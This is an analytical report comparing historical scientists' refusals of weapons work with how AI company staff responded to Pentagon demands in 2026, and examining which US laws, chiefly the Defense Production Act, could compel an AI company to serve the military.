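The sharpest fall in the number of weapons scientists came just after the Second World War, and it had little to do with protest. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, Bethe (1982) recalled that the Los Alamos division responsible for bomb design theory shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight in 1946. Bomb production also fell severely. Most of those who left felt they had done their duty and wanted to return to teaching and open research. Many came back, at least part-time, after the Soviet Union rejected international control of atomic energy. By 1954 the division had more than fifty members.

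The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 led the physicist Edward Teller and others to call for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, and all eight who attended the October meeting opposed the effort. In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), six of them recommended an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on whether the Soviet Union would also renounce the weapon.

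Their main objection was that a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs could hardly be used without killing enormous numbers of civilians. They also argued that the existing stockpile was enough for retaliation. They had technical doubts, but put the chance of success within five years at better than even. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, since the same report asked for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and a study of how to produce more bomb material.

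Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb programme to go ahead in January 1950. Those who feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb were partly right, since the Soviet programme had begun by 1949. Garwin and Gottfried cite the memoirs of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who wrote that Moscow would never have considered an agreement to stop.

Hans Bethe at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, writing in February 1950 that he could not do so in good conscience. He also criticised the programme in public. By that summer he was working on it. The Los Alamos National Laboratory ties his decision to the outbreak of the Korean War in June, but also quotes him as saying that he mainly wanted to show that the bomb would not work. He gave the same motive under questioning in 1954, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. That was awkward to admit at a hearing about a colleague's loyalty, which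 makes it more believable. But he could have tried to disprove the idea in February, and the war may explain why he waited until the summer.

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design for a hydrogen bomb that looked likely to work. Bethe then concluded that if such weapons were possible, the United States should have them first. He spent more than a year at Los Alamos helping to build one, though he continued to call the hydrogen bomb a calamity.

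### Vietnam and the university laboratories, 1965–70

The Vietnam War threatened no American city, and opposition to it spread through universities after the United States sent combat troops in 1965. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had led the explosives work at wartime Los Alamos, stopped advising the Pentagon in early 1968 because of the war. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then the largest university defence contractor, faculty and students called for a one-day halt to research on 4 March 1969 to discuss the misuse of science. According to Physics Today, the new Union of Concerned Scientists held its first public event the day before, where Bethe spoke to a packed hall against a planned missile defence.

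Protesters at MIT directed much of their anger at its Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's Poseidon nuclear missile. After further demonstrations, the university announced in 1970 that it would give up the laboratory. The laboratory became independent in 1973 as the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory and went on to design guidance for the Trident missile. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which had managed the SAGE air-defence project. Stanford separated from the Stanford Research Institute, another large defence contractor, in 1970.

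These separations changed who employed the engineers more than the work they did, as some critics had foreseen. The linguist Noam Chomsky, for example, wanted MIT to keep the laboratory and change its work, because he thought weapons research would be harder to influence once it had left the campus. Separation allowed a university to end its association with missiles, but it did very little to reduce the supply of them.

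### The pledge against missile defence, 1985–86

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as "Star Wars", to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started petitions against it. Signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the American Physical Society.

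Scientists who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) argued that the missile shield would not work and would speed up the arms race. They also worried about lending their reputations to it. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that every application for SDI money would look to Congress like a scientific endorsement. Computer scientists objected too. David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, resigned from an SDI panel because he believed that nobody could make the software trustworthy. Eight people in Berkeley's computer science division signed *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985).

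By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). The following May the organisers counted signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, later put the total at nearly 7,000, including almost 60 per cent of the faculty in the country's top twenty physics departments.

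SDI had many applicants. Its spokesman said that researchers had sent it 3,000 unsolicited basic-research proposals in early 1986 and that it could fund only a tenth of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. He had an interest in making the boycott look weak, but even if only half of the proposals were serious, there were five serious ones for every grant. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell organiser of the boycott, conceded that many people were still willing to do the work. The boycott may have lowered the quality of the applicants, since so many physicists in leading departments had signed, but SDI's chief scientist, James Ionson, said that most signatories worked in fields it did not need.

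Another stated aim of the pledge was to influence politics, and it may have had more effect there. Congress gave the programme about $2.8 billion for 1986, roughly a quarter less than Reagan had requested but about twice the previous year's budget. Concern about the federal deficit could explain the shortfall equally well.

In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared many of the doubts about SDI but warned against pressing colleagues to turn down research. About 90 scientists joined a group that supported the programme, arguing that it was unscientific to oppose the idea so early in its development.

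### Testing the factors

Threats to their own countries brought many scientists into military work in 1914 and 1940, but such threats don't explain every scientist's choice. In an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2022), the bomb designer Ted Taylor said that the Korean War had not increased the pressure he felt at Los Alamos. He remembered excitement about his results. When Bethe visited the laboratory around 1 April 1950, nearly three months before that war began, he found "almost universal hostility" to the advisers' case against the hydrogen bomb. The enthusiasm there did not depend on the Korean War, although the Soviet atomic test may have contributed to it.

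Many scientists joined the atomic bomb project mainly because they feared Germany was ahead. Very few of them left when that fear disappeared in late 1944. By then they had colleagues, an unfinished problem and the prospect of ending the war with Japan. Scientists' choices also didn't follow the threat in 1949, when the advisory committee opposed the hydrogen bomb even though its members had just learned of the Soviet atomic bomb. It therefore seems best to estimate separately how many people would join a military project and how many would leave if their original reason for joining disappeared.

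Scientists often find military research easier to accept when it is far from a finished weapon. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported in June 1986 that, in a random telephone survey of 549 American physicists, 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on missile defence, while 62 per cent opposed deploying it. But distance from the weapon matters less to scientists who object to the whole programme. The professors who signed the pledge refused money even for basic research, because they thought the main harm was the political support their names would give.

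Scientists who depend on military money have more to lose by refusing military work. Staff at government and industrial laboratories seldom controlled where their funds came from, and for some of them signing the SDI pledge would have meant promising to resign. They circulated a letter to Congress instead. University physicists also depended on the Pentagon, which controlled 73 per cent of federal research and development, according to Robert Park of the American Physical Society. In July 1985 Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's nominee to run research, told senators that he was not keen to fund people who spoke out against the Pentagon's aims. Thousands signed the pledge anyway, though most of them were giving up a possible future grant rather than their jobs.

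A draft can supply a laboratory with junior staff, but it may also turn the next class of graduates against the war. Conscription made Haber's gas units attractive during the First World War, and during the Second the US Army sent drafted scientists and technicians to Los Alamos. Conscription wasn't needed to recruit the leading figures in either war, since Haber volunteered and Bethe was still officially an enemy alien when he began. During the Vietnam War, the draft probably strengthened opposition on campuses, especially after the government ended most deferments for graduate students in 1968.

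### Famous names and filled posts

Histories of these episodes concentrate on a few remarkable people, who are a poor sample of scientists. Einstein and Fermi could each be cited as an example of refusal or of cooperation, depending on the year. Einstein refused to sign the German manifesto in 1914, but in 1939 he signed the letter he had drafted with Szilard to alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. According to a recollection on Web of Stories, Fermi told Teller that he hoped the hydrogen bomb would fail and that he would not work on it. By the summer of 1950 Fermi was doing calculations for it with Ulam, although their results counted against Teller's design.

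Petitions and voluntary surveys have a related weakness, because they attract people who feel strongly. In 1986 the retired physicist William Shurcliff wrote to all 1,505 American residents in the National Academy of Sciences and told them he thought missile defence was doomed. Of the 530 who replied, 461 opposed the programme and 20 supported it. The random survey, which had a sampling error of about four percentage points, found much less lopsided opposition and is a better guide to what physicists in general thought. Even a good opinion survey would overstate how many people would give up a job.

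The amount of work lost when scientists refuse also depends on how many others can do the job and whether they are available. SDI had more applicants than it needed, but wartime agencies were often short of researchers, and a large walkout from Los Alamos in 1943 could have delayed the bomb by months. Bethe testified that in 1950 extra staff would hardly have helped the hydrogen bomb project, because nobody yet had a workable idea. The departures of 1946 reduced weapons work more than any of the protests did, because the government had no ready replacements.

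Replacing scientists who decline work can also create security risks. In 1944, Teller declined to lead detailed calculations for the atomic bomb, for reasons unrelated to conscience, and Los Alamos brought in British scientists partly to do them. One was Klaus Fuchs, whom Bethe remembered as very hardworking. Fuchs gave the bomb's plans to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy.

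## Judging whether today's AI researchers would take military work

Frontier AI companies depend little on the Pentagon, so the people who build their models can refuse military work more easily than most scientists could in earlier wars. Surveys suggest that most of them would still accept some military work, and very few have resigned over it. Their willingness depends largely on what the software would do.

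### Google and Project Maven, 2018

Google had an 18-month contract for early work on drone footage for Project Maven. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The petition said that "Google should not be in the business of war". Management let the contract lapse in March 2019 and published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

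The protesters' demand was unusually easy for Google to meet, because the contract was worth only a few million dollars, which Google hardly needed. The same year, Microsoft employees asked their company to drop its bid for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, but Microsoft kept bidding and won it in October 2019.

Google's exit slowed the Pentagon but did not stop it, because engineers at other companies took over the work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* describes the exit as a setback for military AI, and notes that senior defence officials criticised Google for leaving while it continued to work in China. Accounts differ on which companies replaced Google. The Next Web names Palantir, while Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, names Amazon and Microsoft.

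### What surveys found before the Iran war

In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they might resign or threaten to resign if their employer took on military work. That share looks high compared with Maven, where about one person resigned for every 330 who signed the petition, but threatening to resign is a much smaller step than resigning.

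*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports the most detailed survey on military work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies in spring 2020 and received 160 responses. About 38 per cent felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

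Each respondent also read about one hypothetical contract, chosen at random. Among those who read about a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing to work on it. Only 19 people answered about a project to give American soldiers augmented reality headsets for combat, and eight of them (42 per cent) were willing. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 64 per cent. The gap between relief work and combat is too wide to be chance, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

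When respondents chose reasons for accepting from a list, they most often picked an interesting problem, which had also been the main attraction for many at wartime Los Alamos. When they answered in their own words, about 65 per cent mentioned doing good, most often for their country. Among the reasons for refusing, 59 per cent mentioned causing harm. Very few said they would resign or protest in public if their employer bid for the contract they had read about. People who disliked a project mostly said they would avoid it or raise concerns with a manager.

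The question most relevant to a major war was about foreign threats. Among people who already felt positive about Pentagon work, 40 per cent said that a greater threat to the United States would make them more willing. Only 9 per cent of those who felt negative, about 3 of 33 people, said the same. A hypothetical threat apparently strengthened existing support but did little to change opponents' minds. By contrast, 45 per cent of opponents said that administrative or non-combat work would make them more willing.

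RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. Nearly 90 per cent thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). But CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares RAND's survey with CSET's, reports that 71 per cent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Most were comfortable with using AI to manage battlefield supplies or shoot down enemy drones. RAND asked about comfort, while CSET asked about willingness to do the work, and an engineer can be comfortable with a supply system without wanting to build one.

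Both surveys have very low response rates. CSET's comparison of the two gives 1.1 per cent for RAND's survey and 1.4 per cent for its own, based on 164 responses, although the original CSET report gives 4 per cent. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, or people wary of the Pentagon may have been less likely to.

A larger and more recent survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4,260 responses from researchers in at least 92 countries. Respondents were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for AI in healthcare or education. This evidence is less direct, because respondents were not asked whether they would do military work themselves, and more than three-quarters of them worked at universities or research organisations rather than at the companies that build frontier models.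 The paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers responded in June and July 2024, long before the Iran war. When they named their greatest worry about AI, only 0.2 per cent of answers concerned geopolitics.

### Europe, company policies and Israel's reservists

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made military research more respectable in Europe, at least among politicians and investors. Many German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to research for peaceful purposes, and in 2024 Bavaria banned such clauses at its public universities. Helsing, a Munich company that makes military AI and drones, raised €600 million in 2025. These examples don't show how many researchers changed their minds. Military AI was unpopular among O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents as a whole more than two years after the invasion, and about 29 per cent of them worked in the European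 Union.

American companies loosened their policies over the same period. OpenAI did so in January 2024. In November 2024 Meta, whose terms had forbidden military use of its open Llama models, made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Google loosened its policy in February 2025. In a blog post about the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI unit DeepMind, and a co-author cited global competition for AI leadership.

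Executives made these decisions, so the decisions are little direct evidence of researchers' attitudes. But they probably changed who works at the companies. Someone strongly opposed to military work had reason to leave Google after February 2025, and anyone who joined afterwards could have known about the new policy. The staff who faced the Pentagon's demands in 2026 may therefore have been more tolerant of military work than those who protested against Maven.

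Israel provides the clearest recent case of technology workers whose own country was attacked. In the summer of 2023, thousands of reservists said they would stop volunteering for duty in protest at the government's plan to weaken the courts. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, Brothers in Arms, the main group behind the refusals, urged its members to report at once. Israel called up more than 300,000 reservists, and industry groups estimated that they included around a tenth or more of the country's technology workers. Some of these workers joined military AI projects, including the Arabic language model that Unit 8200 was training.

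Most of the reservists had a legal duty to serve, so the size of the call-up is poor evidence of willingness. People who had just refused to volunteer changed their minds, which is better evidence, although they had objected to the government's domestic policy, not to the army's work. Support for the war also weakened, and in April 2025 groups of reservists and veterans, including some from Unit 8200, publicly called for an end to the fighting so that the hostages could be freed. An attack may bring in many more skilled people at the start than the government can count on in the war's second year.

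### The letters and resignations of 2026

In late February 2026, the Pentagon was demanding to use Claude without limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was refusing. Employees at two of its rivals then published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own leaders to refuse the same demands. They believed the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, a strategy they wrote "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

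By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people at Google and 40 at OpenAI had signed the open letter, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted over 450 names soon afterwards, and Nolan reported nearly 900 by 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put the count close to 1,000. The war with Iran began while the list was growing, but so did the Pentagon's action against Anthropic and the argument over OpenAI's contract, so the growth can't be attributed to the war alone.

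OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 26 February that he shared Anthropic's limits and wanted a deal with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. OpenAI signed one the next day, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. After staff complained and customers boycotted ChatGPT, Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The contract term on domestic surveillance followed on 2 March. Staff can take some credit for the new term, but customers were complaining too, and OpenAI kept the contract.

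Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the deal. She thought the company should have deliberated longer about surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal force without human authorisation.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also backed Anthropic in court. Acting in a personal capacity, they filed a brief hours after Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply chain risk. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. Someone who wanted the American military to have better AI could have signed the same brief.

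Google's own negotiations led to another letter in April. More than 580 employees, among them over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not see how anyone used its models on networks cut off from its own systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that a DeepMind researcher later put the number of signatures at around 1,000.

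Google signed anyway, and management told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. Under the contract, the technology "is not intended" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI also read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses. Google's protesters won nothing comparable to the contractual limit on surveillance that OpenAI's protesters had won.

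The public record of resignations is short. In the essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes asking senior people for months to take a stand and being turned down by nearly all of them. Dean, a partial exception, had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018 and agreed to sign the court brief. The essay gives only one side of these conversations, and some of those who declined may have agreed with the Pentagon or thought they could do more by staying.

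### What the staff objected to

Press reports often treat these protests as a single movement against military AI, but the demands differed a good deal.

| Appeal | Signatures | Demand | Would it allow AI to suggest targets for a human to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google petition, 2018 | about 4,000 | Stay out of war | No |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | almost 1,000 | No domestic mass surveillance, no killing without human oversight | Yes |
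| Letter to Jeff Dean, February 2026 | over 100 | The same two limits for Gemini | Yes |
| Internal DeepMind letter | over 100 | No use of its research or models for weapons or autonomous targeting | Unclear |
| Google letter, April 2026 | over 580, later about 1,000 | No classified work | No, since such work is classified |

The letter to Dean, reported in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*, came only from Google's AI staff. Even the April letter was less sweeping than the 2018 petition. The April signers wanted to refuse classified work because they could not monitor it, so trustworthy monitoring might have satisfied some of them.

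People who reject all military work would probably refuse it in any war, but they seem to be a minority. In CSET's sample, less than a quarter felt negative about Pentagon projects, and many of those who did were open to non-combat work.

Objections to weapons without human control rest partly on reliability. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, sympathised with Anthropic and wrote that no current language model should control a fully autonomous lethal weapon. That argument weakens as models improve. Opposition could also weaken if an enemy had such weapons. In a poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them. Researchers may be harder to persuade than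 the public.

Objections to domestic surveillance would probably hold up better in a major war. Being attacked by an enemy is no reason to care less about the privacy of one's neighbours, and a government that fears spies and sabotage would have more reason to watch its own population. Defence officials say they do not intend to conduct mass surveillance. If so, they could satisfy many of the February signers by accepting a firm contractual ban, while giving up little military capability.

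### What share of the staff signed?

The Next Web attributes about 800 of the February signatures to Google and 100 to OpenAI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had nearly 200,000 employees, so the Google signers were about 0.4 per cent of its staff. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000, so at least 1 per cent of its staff signed. But most of Alphabet's employees sell advertising, run data centres or do other work with little connection to military AI. The table shows how much the share can change when the denominator includes only people whose refusal would matter. The figures marked "assumed" are illustrative.

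| Google staff counted | Number | Signers among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alphabet | nearly 200,000 | about 800 | 0.4% |
| People who build Gemini | 6,000 (assumed) | 400 (assumed) | 7% |
| Specialists in training the largest models | 300 (assumed) | 30 (assumed) | 10% |

An official using the first row would dismiss the letter, while a manager using the third might worry about next year's model. The third row comes closest to measuring the risk to AI development, but outsiders can't fill it in because the published counts don't break signers down by job.

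About 5 per cent of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 staff signed the 2018 petition, while between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent of staff signed the April 2026 letter. Opposition has probably not fallen as much as these figures suggest. Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins in April 2024 against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and a third of the 2026 signers stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. According to the DeepMind researcher, many colleagues did not know that the contract or the letter existed. People can't refuse work they don't know about, and only 17 per cent of respondents to CSET's survey said they always knew who was funding their projects.

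Signing is also much easier than leaving. If the February signers at Google had resigned at the same rate as the Maven signers, two or three people would have left.

### What the Iran war can show about an attack at home

Nearly all staff at American AI companies stayed in their jobs during the Iran war, an unpopular war that their own government started and that they could oppose without feeling that they were leaving their families undefended. They would presumably also stay if an enemy attacked their country, so the share who stayed during the Iran war is a rough minimum for that case.

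The evidence is much less useful for forecasting how many would volunteer. The opponents of military work in CSET's survey said that a foreign threat would hardly change their minds, while the Israeli reservists returned within days of a real attack. The Israeli evidence probably deserves more weight because it shows what people did, but it comes from a country with conscription and a long habit of reserve duty. Fewer than 2 per cent of the Silicon Valley engineers in RAND's survey had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20 per cent of those at defence contractors, according to ExecutiveGov.

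"One's own country" also differs among employees of the same company. Of the CSET respondents who gave their citizenship, 19 per cent were not American, and they would struggle to get a security clearance even if they were willing to do military work. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and one of its engineers, Sofia Liguori, signed the April letter in Britain. Its British staff might see a Russian attack on a NATO member as an attack on themselves but feel less involved in an American war in the Pacific.

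### How much leverage staff have

Few researchers have experience with the largest models, and rival companies pay very highly for it. Those who have it can leave without much financial risk, and their employers may need months to replace them. In principle, this gives a few hundred people more power than the 4,000 who signed the Maven letter had. But they would have to act together, and the record so far suggests that most would do no more than sign a letter.

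It seems reasonable to assume that, in a major war, fewer than 1 per cent of staff at frontier companies would resign over military work and around 20 per cent would try to avoid particular projects. The 20 per cent figure is the share of all CSET survey respondents who said they would avoid the contract the survey described. The share would be higher for weapons and lower for logistics, and would probably fall if the researchers' own country were attacked.

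AI systems that do research work could make up part of the loss. If 100 people in a team of 500 refuse to join a project, and AI tools raise the output of the other 400 by 25 per cent, the team produces as much as all 500 did without the tools. But this calculation treats all 500 people as interchangeable. If the 100 include the only people who know how to keep a large training run stable, better coding tools may not help much. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was also already making it harder to organise, because companies were cutting jobs.

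Competition between suppliers further weakens staff's bargaining power, as the Pentagon's quick replacement of Claude showed. If Google's staff had stopped their company from signing, the Pentagon could have used OpenAI or xAI. "We Will Not Be Divided" was therefore an attempt to organise staff across companies. A refusal by one company's staff would matter most if that company had a clear technical lead, for example in finding flaws in an enemy's networks.

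Staff can still affect the terms on which a company works for the military. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of its cloud services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. Employees had protested for months, and some had lost their jobs. Outside publicity helped, as it did at OpenAI five months later, and both companies changed one use while keeping their wider military business.

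### The planned talent reserve

NSPM-11, a national security memorandum from President Trump, sets out plans for a reserve of AI talent from outside the government. The US Army had already tried something similar in June 2025, when it made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, and OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil.

A part-time reserve of 200 experts who each served 30 days a year would contribute 6,000 working days, about as much as 26 full-time employees. They could still be useful for testing models, advising commanders or adapting software to a new kind of jamming, especially if they already had security clearances when a war began. They would not be enough for the government to build its own frontier model, which also takes a company's code, data and computing power.

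The reserve would also draw mainly on people who favour military work, many of whom might already be doing some at their companies. Calling up a specialist who is improving the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT would move her from one military project to another. Israel's technology companies lost staff to the army's call-up in 2023, and small companies found it hardest to cover for them. The reserve would add most if it recruited people whose normal work has no military use, such as university researchers or engineers at companies without defence contracts.

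## Finding which laws could force an AI company to serve the military

A company may refuse military work even when most of its staff would do it, and a government at war then has to decide whether to force the company to comply. American law gives the president strong powers to buy what a company already sells. The president's power to make the company build something new is much less certain, and there is almost no power to make its engineers do the work.

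### Powers from mild to severe

| Power in US law | Who may use it | Trigger | Payment | What a court can examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | The president, or departments acting for him | A judgement that national defence needs it, even in peacetime | The contract price | Whether the order fits the statute and its rules |
| Allocation of materials and services | The same | The same, plus a finding of scarcity before controlling a whole market | The price of what the government buys, but seldom the lost sales | The same, and whether the government has taken property |
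| Direction of staff | Nobody, until Congress passes a law | Whatever that law required | Wages | Whether the law is constitutional |
| Temporary seizure | The president, under older mobilisation statutes | A company's refusal of certain defence orders | Fair compensation or rent | Whether a statute allows it |
| Permanent ownership | An agency with authority and money from Congress | A public use | Market value | Mostly the price |

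A priority order puts the government ahead of a company's other customers. If the Pentagon placed one for computing time, a cloud company would have to run the Pentagon's job before a bank's, at the ordinary price. With allocation, the government decides how much of something each customer may have, as it did with steel, copper and aluminium during the Korean War. Today it could reserve a share of the country's AI chips for military work. That would hurt a developer short of chips even if the government gave the developer no orders.

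The United States has no general law that lets the government direct civilians to particular jobs, and priority orders under the Defense Production Act don't cover employment contracts. President Roosevelt asked for a national service law in January 1944, but Congress never passed one, even with more than ten million Americans in uniform. Congress could revive conscription, which ended in 1973. A conscripted engineer would have to follow orders, but an officer would find it hard to tell whether she was doing her best work.

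Two older statutes still allow the government to seize a company's plant temporarily. The first applies in war or when war is imminent. If a company refuses an order for a product it usually makes or is capable of making, the government may take over its plant and pay rent. The second is part of the draft law and covers certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote both for factories, and no court has decided whether a data centre is a "plant" or whether a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are a "product".

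Permanent ownership would be very expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. If a developer were worth $1 trillion, buying it would cost about as much as the US spends on defence in a year. The government might take only the model weights, but it would probably have to pay for those too, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. Their value would be hard to set, because they might be out of date within months.

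### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. In 1953 it let four of the law's seven original titles expire, including the one that let the government requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president therefore can't use this law to seize an AI company.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out the three titles of the Defense Production Act that remain in force. Title I lets the president give government orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities when he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". That wording leaves a judge little room to question whether an order was needed. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year, mostly for ordinary military goods, and few suppliers object. Wilfully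 disobeying an order is a crime with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier AI company, but the risk of prison might deter its executives from refusing.

Under Title I, the president can control the general distribution of a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. An ordinary priority order doesn't have to meet this scarcity test, although the Congressional Research Service describes the test as a condition for using Title I. The test fits chips much better than AI models, because one customer can use a model without using it up for the others.

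Title III lets the government expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the Act in its 2027 budget, mostly for goods such as chemicals, minerals and missiles. Congress had provided at least $13.1 billion since 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. Title VII defines terms and grants several other powers, including one to form voluntary agreements with industry.

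Presidents have used the Defense Production Act on AI companies before, but only to get information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The best-known uses of the Defense Production Act during the Iran war have relied on cooperation and money more than compulsion. In June 2026 Trump invoked it to let munitions makers form voluntary agreements about supply-chain bottlenecks (CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). On 22 October he invoked it again to allow financial incentives for oil production and refining, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.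 These cases are a poor guide to what a president would do with a supplier that refused, because arms makers and oil companies want more government business.

The Act is in force, but Congress has extended it only for short periods since it lapsed in October and November 2025. The latest extension, in the stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). If the Act lapses again, agencies will not be able to issue new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. The section on voluntary agreements does not expire.

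A lapse would probably matter less in a major war than it sounds. The Act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, throughout the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush used the older mobilisation statutes instead. Congress could also renew the Act within days if the country were under attack.

Congress may also narrow the law. A House bill would extend the law to 2031 but allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. It would hardly restrain a president in a major war, who could declare the emergency himself, but it would make it somewhat harder to pressure an AI company in peacetime.

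### The same model on new terms, or a retrained model?

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that the legal answer depends on whether the government demands the existing model without the contractual usage restrictions or demands that the company retrain the model to stop refusing requests. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat and turned to a supply chain risk designation, so no court has had to decide the question.

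The government has a reasonable case for demanding the existing model. The company already sells it to the military, and removing a contract term doesn't require changing the code. The Act also lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he considers necessary. If a steelmaker couldn't sell plate to the Navy on condition that the Navy never fired its guns, it is hard to see why a software company should be able to set similar limits on the use of its model.

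An AI company's best argument for refusing a priority order comes from the Commerce Department's rules, which let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The company could argue that its usage restrictions are such terms because it applies them to everyone. The argument would be weaker if the company had already relaxed the restrictions for some customers, and it would fail if a court read "terms of sale" to mean only things like price and delivery.

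Retraining is harder to compel. The same rules allow a supplier to reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, and a model without refusals looks like a different item. Joel Dodge of Vanderbilt University told Courthouse News that the Act had never been used to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also tend to require clear wording from Congress before they let the executive claim a new power of great economic or political importance. The Act was written for steel and aluminium and has no such wording on training AI.

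Government lawyers would answer that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology, and that the president may place orders with anyone he finds capable of filling them. They could also cite Trump's order in March 2020 that his officials use Title I to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a medical company and never challenged the order in court, so the episode leaves open whether a company could have refused.

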